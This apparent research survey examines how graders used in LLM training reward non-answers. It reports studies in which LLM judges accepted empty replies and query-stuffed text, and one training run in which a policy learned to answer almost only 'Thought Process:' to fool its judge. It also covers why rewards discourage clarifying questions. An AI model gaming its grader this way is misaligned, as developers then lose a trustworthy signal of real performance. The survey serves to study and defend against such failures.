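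Before training, a developer can score a few made-up replies to each kind of prompt: the bare correct answer, the question repeated, a full sentence with a wrong fact, and the same sentence cut off early. If the bare answer doesn't score highest, the developer needs to change the references or the score. The same test would also be useful for graders that compare meaning instead of spelling, since an echo is close to the question in meaning too.

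## Do learned graders also reward answers that repeat the question?

Replacing a word count with a language model partly solves the problem, because a model can match "fell" with "collapsed" and is less likely to mark down a correct answer for its wording. But a score that compares the meaning of a question and a reply can still favour a reply that restates the question. LLM judges have also accepted random words with the user's query inserted, and even a single colon.

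Those results show that a person can construct a reply that fools a grader. There is less evidence on whether a policy finds such replies during training. In one training run from 2025, a policy did find one, but it was the phrase "Thought Process:" rather than a repetition of the question.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A network computes it, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual way to compare the embeddings of a question $q$ and an answer $a$ is *cosine similarity*:

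$$\cos(q,a) = \frac{q \cdot a}{\|q\|\,\|a\|}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

If a developer measures relevance by the cosine similarity between question and reply, a reply that repeats the question exactly gets the highest possible score, as it does with word overlap, because any list of numbers has a cosine of 1 with itself. A paraphrase of the question should score almost as high, while a correct answer such as "1940" to a question about a bridge would probably score low.

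The developer could instead compare the reply with a reference answer, much as Su and colleagues did with peer reviews. A reply that just repeats the question would then no longer automatically get the highest score. But "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1950" differs from the correct sentence by one digit, so its embedding is likely to be very close to the reference's, and the embedding of a fluent reply that only restates the question may be almost as close.

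### Generating a question from the answer

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed a less direct comparison for systems that look up documents before they answer. Their *answer relevance* score takes three steps:

1. A language model reads the reply, without the original question, and writes $n$ questions that the reply might be answering.
2. An embedding model converts the original question and the generated ones into lists of numbers.
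3. A program averages the cosine similarity between the original question $q$ and each generated question $q_i$:

$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(q, q_i)$$

If a reply drifts into the history of suspension bridges, the generated questions should drift too, and the score should fall. So the method has some protection against padding. It has much less against an echo, as one can see by guessing which questions a model would generate from different replies to the bridge question:

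| Reply | Likely generated question | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | In what year did the Battle of Britain take place? | Low |
| The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 | In what year did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse? | Near 1 |
| The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1950 | In what year did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse? | Near 1 |
| The year the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed | In what year did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse? | Near 1 |

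A model would infer the same question from each of the last three replies, so they get the same score. Wang and colleagues call different behaviours that earn the same reward an equivalence class. The bare answer scores lowest because a model can't infer from "1940" alone that the user asked about a bridge.

Es and colleagues acknowledge that answer relevance does not consider whether a reply is true. They use a second score for that, *faithfulness*, which is the share of the reply's claims that the retrieved documents support. A reply that only repeats the question could score well on this too. "The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in a particular year" makes one claim, which the documents would support, so its faithfulness would be 1.

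None of this is an experimental result, since Es and colleagues did not test restatements. They wrote questions about 50 Wikipedia pages with ChatGPT's help, had ChatGPT answer each question once normally and once "in an incomplete manner", and asked people which answer was more relevant. Answer relevance matched their choice 78% of the time. ChatGPT's own scores out of ten matched it only 52% of the time, so answer relevance was clearly the better method, at least for incomplete answers.

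*ragR* (2026), an R package, still uses this formula, computing answer relevance as an average cosine similarity. Both projects use the score to evaluate systems, not to train them, so neither shows how a policy would behave if the score were the reward.

### Query words in irrelevant text

An LLM judge reads the question and the reply together, so it should detect a missing answer. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested this on search results in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. They asked nine language models to rate 4,222 passages that search systems had returned for 129 queries, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

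Human assessors rated 33% of the passages 2 or higher. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 gave those ratings to 53% of the passages, Cohere's Command-R+ to 84% and GPT-4o to 32%. The passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

That difference suggests that the query's words influenced the judges' ratings, but it could also have other causes. So the researchers built passages that were certain to be irrelevant. For each of 53 queries, they combined 100 random English words and inserted the query at a random point. The correct rating for every passage was 0. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of them a 3, which the prompt defined as meaning that the passage "contains the exact answer". It made fewer mistakes when the researchers scattered the query's words separately or used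 a longer prompt.

They also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and the human assessors had rated 0. GPT-4 rated more of these above 0, but mostly gave them a 1, which means the passage seems related to the query but does not answer it. That is a much milder error, and the rating is arguably fair, since the passage now mentions the topic.

Most of the models overrated the random text to some degree, but GPT-4o, the newest of the three OpenAI models, mostly did not. Adding a sentence that claimed the passage was relevant raised scores less than adding the query did. Every large model except Command-R+ gave a 0 to all the random passages that began with this claim.

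The simplest prompt agreed well with human ratings but was the easiest to fool. A developer who checks a judge only by its average agreement with people can miss this weakness, because ordinary test sets contain few passages built to exploit it.

The experiment is close to the echo problem, since the text contains the user's question and no answer. But it used search passages rather than chat replies, and a fluent echo may be easier or harder to spot than a query surrounded by nonsense.

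### Replies with no content at all

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a reply, and asked whether the reply's final answer matched the reference. This should be much easier than grading a reply without the correct answer. They used ten replies that couldn't match: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

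The questions came from five test sets, three of mathematics problems and two of general questions. This is how often some of the judges accepted the empty replies:

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one reply on any one test set. Claude Sonnet 4's worst case was for a blank space, which it accepted as the answer to more than half of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school mathematics problems. These judges were prompted to answer "NO" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

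Larger judges were not safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined few false acceptances with good agreement with GPT-4o, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large model tends to solve the problem itself and then compare its own solution, rather than the reply, with the reference. This would explain why Qwen2.5-72B accepted more empty replies on school arithmetic (87.6%) than on olympiad-level problems (54.0%), which it would more often get wrong. The explanation fits Llama-3-70B less well, because that model accepted 89.1% of empty replies on the olympiad-level problems, most of which it presumably couldn't solve.

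*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) later searched automatically for short replies of this kind and found that six open-weight judges still accepted them at high rates.

It is unclear whether the weakness has shrunk since. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 on random passages, and o1 did better than GPT-4o on empty replies, but Claude Sonnet 4, the newest commercial judge Zhao and colleagues tested, was not the most resistant. All of these models are old as of late 2026, so their error rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current judges.

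### When training finds the flaw

Zhao and colleagues found the problem by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During training, the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

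The run's KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.01. By the formula for the optimal policy, one extra point of reward at that coefficient multiplies an answer's relative probability by exp(100), or about 10^43. (The researchers also rescaled the rewards, so the true factor was different.) A reply that the starting model almost never wrote could easily become the trained model's usual answer.

A policy learns a trick like this only if two conditions hold. First, it must already produce the reply occasionally, or the update has nothing to reinforce. "Thought process:" is a common way to begin a solution, so the policy only had to stop early. Second, the reply must earn more reward on average than an honest attempt. If a judge accepts an empty reply 90% of the time and always accepts a correct one, an honest attempt earns more only when the policy is more than 90% likely to be right. If the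 judge accepts empty replies only 15% of the time, the trick still earns more on hard questions, where the policy is less than 15% likely to be right.

An echo probably meets the first condition, because models often restate a question before they answer it. It meets the second only if the judge accepts a bare restatement often enough. Neither Alaofi's team nor Zhao's gave judges the bare question as a reply, so their results don't show how often that happens.

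People can find a grader's weakness in much the same way, by trying answers and keeping what scores well. In 2020 a 12-year-old in southern California got 50% on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online teaching platform. The mark came back in less than a second, according to Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades*, and his mother realised that an algorithm was grading him. By trial and error they found a method that worked, which The Independent quotes as two full sentences followed by "a word salad of all possibly applicable keywords". He got 100% on every assignment after that.

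One question asked how Constantinople's location had helped the Byzantine Empire. The boy's list included "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India" and "China", according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, mentions that some other students got a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box.

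A reader's comment on the Techdirt article helps to explain this. According to the comment, the company's website said that answers to certain questions got 0% if they contained no keyword and 100% if they contained at least one. Copying the question would then earn full marks whenever the question contained a keyword. Edgenuity defended itself by saying that the algorithm should not "supplant" grading by teachers, according to the education blog Curmudgucation (2020).

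The Edgenuity case shows that an echo can earn full marks from a real grader, and that students could discover this from their scores without seeing the grading code. A policy in training also learns from scores, and it gets many thousands of attempts. But Edgenuity's grader seems to have looked for words on a list, so the case isn't evidence about embeddings or LLM judges.

### Which defences hold up?

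A reference answer in the judge's prompt is not enough, since all of Zhao's judges had one. The same team tried two further changes to the prompt. One removed the question, so that the judge saw only the reply and the reference. The other asked the judge to reason step by step, and took a majority vote over five attempts. These are the average rates at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted the ten empty replies:

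| Test set | Ordinary prompt | Question removed | Reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH (high-school mathematics) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME (olympiad-level mathematics) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Multi-subject RLVR (facts and common sense) | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |

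Removing the question worked very well for mathematics, which supports the idea that the judge had been solving the problems itself. It should also help against replies that repeat the question, because the judge can't reward a resemblance it can't see. But it did little on the open-ended questions, where the judge often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. Reasoning and voting were unreliable, and with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as judge, they raised the average from 12.6% to 40.4%.

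Training the judge gave the best results. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train a judge from Qwen2.5-7B. They added 20,000 replies cut off after the first sentence, all marked wrong. The examples they print nearly repeat the question. For a question about the mode, median and average of some students' donations, the reply is only that one needs to find those three figures.

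The new judge accepted the ten empty replies only 0.1% of the time, although none of them had been in its training data, and it agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. But most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 answers. A judge trained on those alone accepted the empty replies 1.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The extra examples mattered most in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

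Zhao and colleagues did not report how their judge rates full restatements of the question, or what happens to a policy trained against it for a long time. A judge like this might also learn to reject clarifying questions because, like restatements, they contain no answer.

A program that checks for the requested fact can replace the judge. For the bridge question, it could look for a year in the reply and compare it with 1940, so a reply that only repeated the question or consisted of a colon would get no reward. But programs often fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. On VerifyBench, a test of answer checkers, a rule-based mathematics checker gave the right verdict 67% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. Part of that gap is due to the test including answers that aren't mathematical. A simple check works much better for dates, names and numbers than for explanations.

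Before training, developers can also submit each question to the grader as if it were the reply, and require a score of zero. This test takes almost no effort and would have exposed the flaw in Edgenuity's grader. Cosine similarity between question and reply fails it, because a copy of the question gets the maximum score. If a yes-or-no judge rejects all the copies when tested on 300 randomly chosen questions, the developer can be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of such replies.

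Subtracting the control's score from the reward would not help in GRPO. Every answer to the same prompt would lose the same amount, and so would the group's average, so the advantages would not change. The developer would instead have to drop prompts on which the control scores well, or give zero to any answer that doesn't score higher than the control. These rules follow from the arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues did not test them.

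A grader that rejects one control answer may still accept others. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "The solution" 7.6% of the time and "Solution:" 36.6% of the time. A useful set of controls would therefore include the bare question, several restatements of it, an empty reply and a few stock openings. Developers should also read some of the policy's highest-scoring replies during training. A sudden drop in length revealed the policy that wrote "Thought Process:", but a policy that learned to repeat the question in replies of normal length would not show that drop.

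## Why does an on-topic reward count against clarifying questions?

A grader that has learned to reject empty replies may also reject useful questions. If a user asks "Who was the president?" without giving a country or year, a good reply is "Which country, and when?" That reply doesn't name a president, so a grader that checks whether the reply addresses the request will probably score "Barack Obama" higher, even though it is only a guess.

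The clarifying question helps one turn later, when the user says "France, in 1985" and the model can answer "François Mitterrand". A reward based on a single reply is calculated before then, so it doesn't include that benefit.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that people who label preference data are in a similar position. They rank candidate replies without seeing where each would lead, so they may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question. In one example, both GPT-4 and Gemini assumed a single meaning of "football". Zhang and colleagues say they are only speculating that this way of labelling explains why models seldom ask.

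That explanation is right only if graders score clarifying questions low and training on those scores makes the model ask fewer of them. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but not all of it in one experiment.

### How a question loses points

A clarifying question such as "Which country, and when?" loses points because graders usually look for more than relevance. The question is on topic, so a score for topic alone should give it full marks. But a judge prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026), for example, calls for a score from 1 to 10 based on relevance, accuracy and depth, among other things. A clarifying question has little depth and makes no claim that could be accurate.

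The yes-or-no prompt in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) is stricter. It tells the judge to work out the correct answer independently and to output NO if the reply is incomplete or ambiguous. A judge that followed this literally would reject every clarifying question, which is reasonable when each question has one answer but would be a problem when requests are ambiguous.

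Suppose a model writes four replies to the question about the president. Two say Obama, one says Mitterrand and one asks which country the user means. If the judge assumes that the user meant the United States and accepts only Obama, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update discourages the clarifying question as much as the wrong guess.

A milder preference can also have a large effect. Suppose the starting model responds to an ambiguous request with a question 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, and the grader scores questions two points lower than guesses. The optimal policy then asks about 1.5% of the time when β is 1, and almost never when β is 0.1.

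Developers could learn from what users write next, but most of those messages contain little information about the reply. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *WildReward*, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, about 82% of users' next messages expressed no view of the reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

### What the model writes instead

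A model that doesn't ask can guess one reading of the question and answer that, as with the reply "Barack Obama". The reply is good if the guess is right but, like the guessed roasting time, it doesn't show that it is a guess.

A model can also answer every reading of an ambiguous question. That works well for "Who played Annie?", an example from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), because the model can name the actresses from the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions in one line. But a list of everyone "the president" could refer to would run to hundreds of names, and the user would have to find the right one.

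Or the model can keep its reply general: "That depends on the country and the period. Presidents usually serve fixed terms, so check an official source for the dates." This reply identifies the missing information but doesn't ask for it.

The long list and the general reply are both over-cautious. They protect the model from being wrong, but leave the user with work that one short question would have saved.

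The grader's instructions affect which of these replies scores highest. Under the yes-or-no prompt, the judge is also supposed to reject a reply that gives the right answer alongside conflicting ones, which favours a confident guess. A judge that gives credit for depth may score the list higher.

A length bonus favors the over-cautious replies. With the earlier bonus of 0.005 per token and β at 0.1, a list that is 70 tokens longer than the clarifying question has its probability relative to the question multiplied by about 33, before accounting for the grader's other preferences. The bonus doesn't help "Barack Obama", which is even shorter than the question, unless the model pads it.

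Language models often try to cover too much in real conversations. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. The language models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while the people playing assistants did so in 5%. That category includes ordinary padding, so not all of these replies took the place of a question. The long replies to YapBench's near-empty prompts, such as "fix this", are clearer examples of an answer given in place of a question.

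### Do graders score questions lower?

The most direct evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which tested an LLM judge that scored one reply at a time. The judge gave "overton" responses an average of 8.48 out of 10 and scored clarifying responses lower. Researchers usually use "overton" for a reply that covers the range of reasonable answers, so the judge seems to have scored covering that range above asking a question. Overton replies also tend to be longer, which may explain part of the difference.

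This result comes from one judge, which was not a reward model trained on preference data. The Focus part of RewardBench 2, the best-known test of whether those models notice off-topic answers, doesn't settle the matter either. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took 495 ordinary requests and used a language model to rewrite them slightly. Answers to the altered requests are fluent but miss the point of the original ones. The reward model scores one normal answer and three of these off-topic answers, and passes if the normal answer gets the highest score. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

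Most leading models do very well. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in several of the length experiments, scored 98.4%. General-purpose models acting as judges scored somewhat lower. Claude Opus 4 got 86.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80.5%.

A high score on Focus shows that a reward model can recognise an answer to the wrong request, but not how it would score a clarifying question, because the test compares answers only with other answers. A reward model could score 98% on Focus and still mark down every clarifying question. Developers could easily test for this by collecting ambiguous requests, writing a good clarifying question and a confident guess for each, and comparing the scores. The same test should include clear requests, where the direct answer should score higher than a question.

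### Does preference training make models ask less?

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, concluded that preference training was partly to blame. It counted three *grounding acts*, which people use to make sure they understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions that ask for more detail, and acknowledgements such as "I see".

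The team took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and charity fundraising. For each message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified the grounding acts in GPT-3.5's messages and the human ones.

The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act. (The rates in the paper give a slightly smaller gap, about 73% when averaged over the three acts and three datasets.) These were the shares of turns with a clarifying question:

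| Conversations | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% |
| English lessons | 3.77% | 0.57% |
| Fundraising | 0.28% | 0% |

The model never asked for clarification in two of the three datasets. In one of those two, the human fundraisers asked for it in only about 3 of every 1,000 turns, so the model's zero means little. The other two datasets are better evidence of a gap between the model and people, though only for a model that is now several years old.

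To look for a cause, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in two stages. It first learned to imitate chat answers, and then they applied direct preference optimisation with the UltraFeedback dataset. They tested both versions on the emotional-support conversations, with these results and 95% margins of error:

| Share of turns | After imitation | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
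| Clarifying questions | 0.47% ± 0.5 | 0.93% ± 0.8 |
| Follow-up questions | 20.03% ± 3.1 | 15.99% ± 2.7 |
| Acknowledgements | 12.08% ± 3.4 | 19.11% ± 4.1 |

The rate of clarifying questions in the first row doubled after preference training, though it should have fallen if training had taught the model not to ask them. The margins of error overlap so much that the true rate could have moved either way. Follow-up questions became less common, but acknowledgements increased by more, so the model produced slightly more grounding acts overall.

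Before preference training began, the model already asked for clarification far less often than people did. It had learned to imitate a dataset in which only 11.83% of samples contained a question from the assistant. Imitation may therefore explain more of the gap than the later reward does.

The stronger evidence concerns when the model asks. The researchers measured how often the model used a grounding act at the same point as the human, beyond what chance would produce. They saved ten versions of the model during preference training, and this agreement tended to fall as training went on. For clarifying questions, the correlation between training steps and agreement was −0.78. But all ten versions came from one run, and at a rate of around 1%, there are only about ten clarifying questions per version to compare. The researchers also started preference training from the version with the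 best agreement, which made some decline likely.

They found a similar pattern in 7-billion-parameter Llama models that other researchers had trained on feedback from real people. After PPO, grounding acts became 7.0% less common on average, and agreement with people fell by 39.0%. After direct preference optimisation, the drops were 12.1% and 42.5%. The Mistral result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one run or to UltraFeedback. However, these averages combine clarifying questions with follow-ups and acknowledgements, which are much more common.

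In the UltraFeedback preference data, 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. A model trained on these pairs could learn to associate questions with worse answers. However, the count included questions of any kind, even those that don't ask for clarification, such as "Would you like more examples?"

There is fair evidence that preference training made these models worse at choosing when to use grounding acts, but only weak evidence that it made them ask fewer clarifying questions. None of these experiments isolated the effect of an on-topic reward. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing the single-reply explanation. They compared ordinary preference labels with labels based on the next exchange, and the labels based on the next exchange gave better answers.

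### How often do newer models ask?

In the WildChat and Bing Chat logs, the models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and users in 6% of theirs. Shaikh and colleagues describe the models as three times less likely than people to clarify, but the people in these logs wanted help and the models were giving it. In MultiWOZ, the people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns.

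The difference is clearer for follow-up questions. Users of the two chatbots asked 15.6 times as many as the models, while MultiWOZ users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The annotators often struggled to tell follow-ups from clarifications, so the 2% figures are not reliable on their own.

Users also had to correct the assistant more often when it was a language model. About 18% of user turns in the chatbot logs corrected a misunderstanding, compared with 3% in MultiWOZ. The tasks differed, so a lack of questions may explain only part of the difference.

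The same researchers then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a separate model to predict how users would continue, and kept messages for which it had predicted correctly. The correct response is a clarifying question if the user went on to correct the assistant or clarify something, and a follow-up question if the user went on to develop the task.

The seven models tested, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked the expected kind of question only 2.22% of the time. When no question was needed, they avoided asking one 96.09% of the time. Some of the labels are debatable. "I need to remove a heart" clearly needs a clarifying question, but many people who ask "What causes tailbone pain?" would rather have a list of common causes first.

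Su and Cardie tested whether models fail to ask because they don't notice the ambiguity. They used 1,000 Google queries from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. When asked to judge the questions for ambiguity, most of the ten models recognised the ambiguous ones 60–80% of the time. When asked to answer them, the models typically answered directly more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

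Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask clarifying questions even less often. The models seem to have treated the passages mainly as a sign that they could answer, though the passages could also have shown that a question had several possible answers.

Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers and so teaches models not to point out ambiguities they have detected. They did not test this by training a model. Their instructions to the models also asked for a direct answer, which may have made clarifying questions less likely. The models often labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so a correct label doesn't always mean that a model had detected the ambiguity.

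Other results suggest that recent models can ask good questions when the task requires them. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole conversations on whether, and how efficiently, the model works out what the user meant. GPT-4.1, which rarely asked anything in Su and Cardie's test, came close to the best possible score, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. Simple changes to the prompt also shifted the balance between finishing quickly and finding out what the user wanted. Models may therefore ask few questions in ordinary chat more because of their default behavior than because they lack the ability.

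Reasoning may also help models ask for clarification. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that reasoning models asked more questions than earlier models without reasoning. Llama 2 asked 276 questions under an ordinary prompt and up to 327 when prompted to reason first. Most of the models in these studies are old by late 2026, so current models may ask more or less often than they did.

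### Why answering first can be right

A clarifying question takes the user's time, and the most likely reading of a query is often the right one. AmbigQA's annotators found more than one possible answer for about 56% of the Google queries they examined. A model that asked for clarification on more than half of ordinary searches would be tiresome to use.

People often guess too. When human participants in the 2025 study came to the ambiguous references to location that experts had marked, they asked no clarifying questions and acted on what they assumed the speaker meant. If a grader prefers an answer over a clarifying question, that preference may partly reflect how people like to work.

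Models that ask more may also ask at the wrong times. Without supporting passages, several of Su and Cardie's models labelled more than half of the clear questions as ambiguous, and asking for clarification each time would be a nuisance. In the 2023 study, Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where appropriate, without overdoing it. Its follow-up rate in the emotional-support conversations rose from 10.76% to 42.32%, well above the human rate of 27.87%. It also began to ask a few clarifying questions, but their timing matched the human supporters' no better than chance.

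There is less evidence about how much needless questions annoy users. Shaikh's team cites earlier work by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz for the point that constant checking can be irritating. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chou and Hsu to support the view that people with simple requests prefer a direct, concise reply to a long exchange. Neither team measured annoyance.

Guessing is easiest to defend when the user can see and correct a mistake. Someone who meant the French president can answer "Barack Obama" with "No, France in 1985", which takes no more turns than answering a clarifying question. But a person with a medical problem may not realise that the model has assumed something about their symptoms. A counsellor who hears a possible sign of suicidal intent needs to ask what the person meant before giving advice. An on-topic reward that gives lower scores to replies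 without an answer would discourage the counsellor's question as much as a needless one about which president the user meant.

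## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

The counsellor's question is clearly worth asking, but the one about the president may waste the user's time. A clarifying question is justified when the improvement to the answer is worth more, on average, than the time and effort it takes from the user.

By the 1960s, decision theorists were judging whether an experiment was worth running by comparing the outcomes they expected with and without its result. Rao and Daumé III (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used the same idea to rank clarifying questions about an online post. A reward for a single reply doesn't count how much the answer to a clarifying question would improve later replies.

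### The rule and an example

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state the rule for language models. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the user meant $\theta$, and $U(\theta,a)$ the worth of answer $a$ to a user who meant that. If the model answers now, the best it can expect is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

A reply $y$ to a question $q$ changes the probabilities to $b_y$. The *value of information* is the average value of the best answer after the reply, minus the value of the best answer now:

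$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The model should ask if this exceeds the cost of the question to the user.

Suppose a request has two possible meanings. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a clarifying question subtracts 0.1. The model can also answer both meanings, which subtracts 0.07 because the user has more to read.

| | Readings at 60% and 40% | Readings at 95% and 5% |
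|---|---|---|
| Guess the likelier reading | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Ask, then answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Answer both readings | 0.93 | 0.93 |

If the model can't answer both interpretations, it should ask when the likelier one has a probability of 60% and guess when it has a probability of 95%. If it can answer both, it should never ask in this example, because reading one extra answer is less trouble than dealing with a question. If a third interpretation lowers the value of listing every answer by another 0.07, to 0.86, asking is better unless one interpretation is at least 90% likely.

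Asking is the best choice when its burden on the user is smaller than both the burden of reading the full list and the chance that the best guess is wrong. Sometimes the full list is short. For the roast chicken question, "About 45 minutes per kilo, plus 20 minutes" covers every weight in one line, so the model doesn't need to ask how heavy the bird is.

People make roughly these choices. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 participants scenes such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, name only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. Uncertainty about the customer's taste led participants to list all the drinks more often when there were few, and to ask more often when there were many.

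In another experiment, participants imagined a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They were more inclined to ask which cabinet when there were two than when there was one, but a third made no further difference, even though it made a lucky guess less likely. They were also slightly more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Because the scenes were imagined, these choices may not match what people do when they are busy.

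### When the user can correct a wrong guess

In the table, a wrong answer ends the conversation. If the user always notices a wrong guess, and having to correct it lowers the value of the right answer from 1 to 0.9, then a guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which is better than asking. If the user notices only half of the wrong guesses, guessing is worth 0.78, and the model should ask.

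*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that makes this comparison. It generates several things the user might have meant, simulates the user's replies to a question and corrections to an answer, and then asks or answers, depending on which has the higher expected value. The researchers tested it on ambiguous factual queries, with a language model playing the user. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct it, while the other methods needed more.

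Telling a model to reason harder did not have the same effect. At any reasoning effort setting above low, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its accuracy did not improve consistently. Reasoning models may ask more than older models, as the study of ambiguous references to location found, but this result suggests that extra reasoning goes into the answer rather than into deciding whether to ask.

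### Giving the model a price list

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to choose between asking, listing and guessing according to prices in its prompt. The reward for a conversation is

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words in the final answer}$$

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $\alpha$ is the price of a question and $\beta$ the price of a word. Suppose the likelier of two readings has a probability of 90%, and answering both takes ten more words than answering one. Leaving out the words that every answer needs, the choices are worth:

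| Price of a question | Price of a word | Guess | Ask | List both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 90 | 98 | 50 | Ask |
| 20 | 0.1 | 90 | 80 | 99 | List |
| 20 | 5 | 90 | 80 | 50 | Guess |

The training method is *self-play*, in which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. Both began as Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. The program gives the simulated user an ambiguous query and one of its meanings, but the assistant sees only the query and the penalties. The assistant may ask one question before it answers for one or more meanings. The simulated user then picks the part of the answer that fits the intended meaning, and the program compares that part with the correct answer.

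Berant and colleagues generated 192 conversations per query, with each penalty drawn at random from three values. For every query and pair of penalties, they found the course of action with the highest average reward across the possible meanings. Averaging matters because a lucky guess can get a higher reward than a sensible question in a single conversation. They then trained the assistant to imitate the best conversations that took that course of action. They repeated the process three times, using the newly trained assistant each time.

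They tested the result on AmbigQA, where the assistant answers from memory, and on PACIFIC, where it has a financial document containing the answer. These are the averages for ambiguous queries over all nine pairs of prices:

| | AmbigQA accuracy | AmbigQA reward | PACIFIC accuracy | PACIFIC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 14.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 | 42.4 |
| Always ask, then answer | 16.3 | −9.6 | 62.7 | 45.5 |
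| Always list | 15.7 | −46.5 | 54.6 | −21.4 |
| Untrained model, told the prices | 16.2 | −34.5 | 55.3 | 11.5 |
| Trained model, told the prices | 19.9 | 6.6 | 65.7 | 54.3 |

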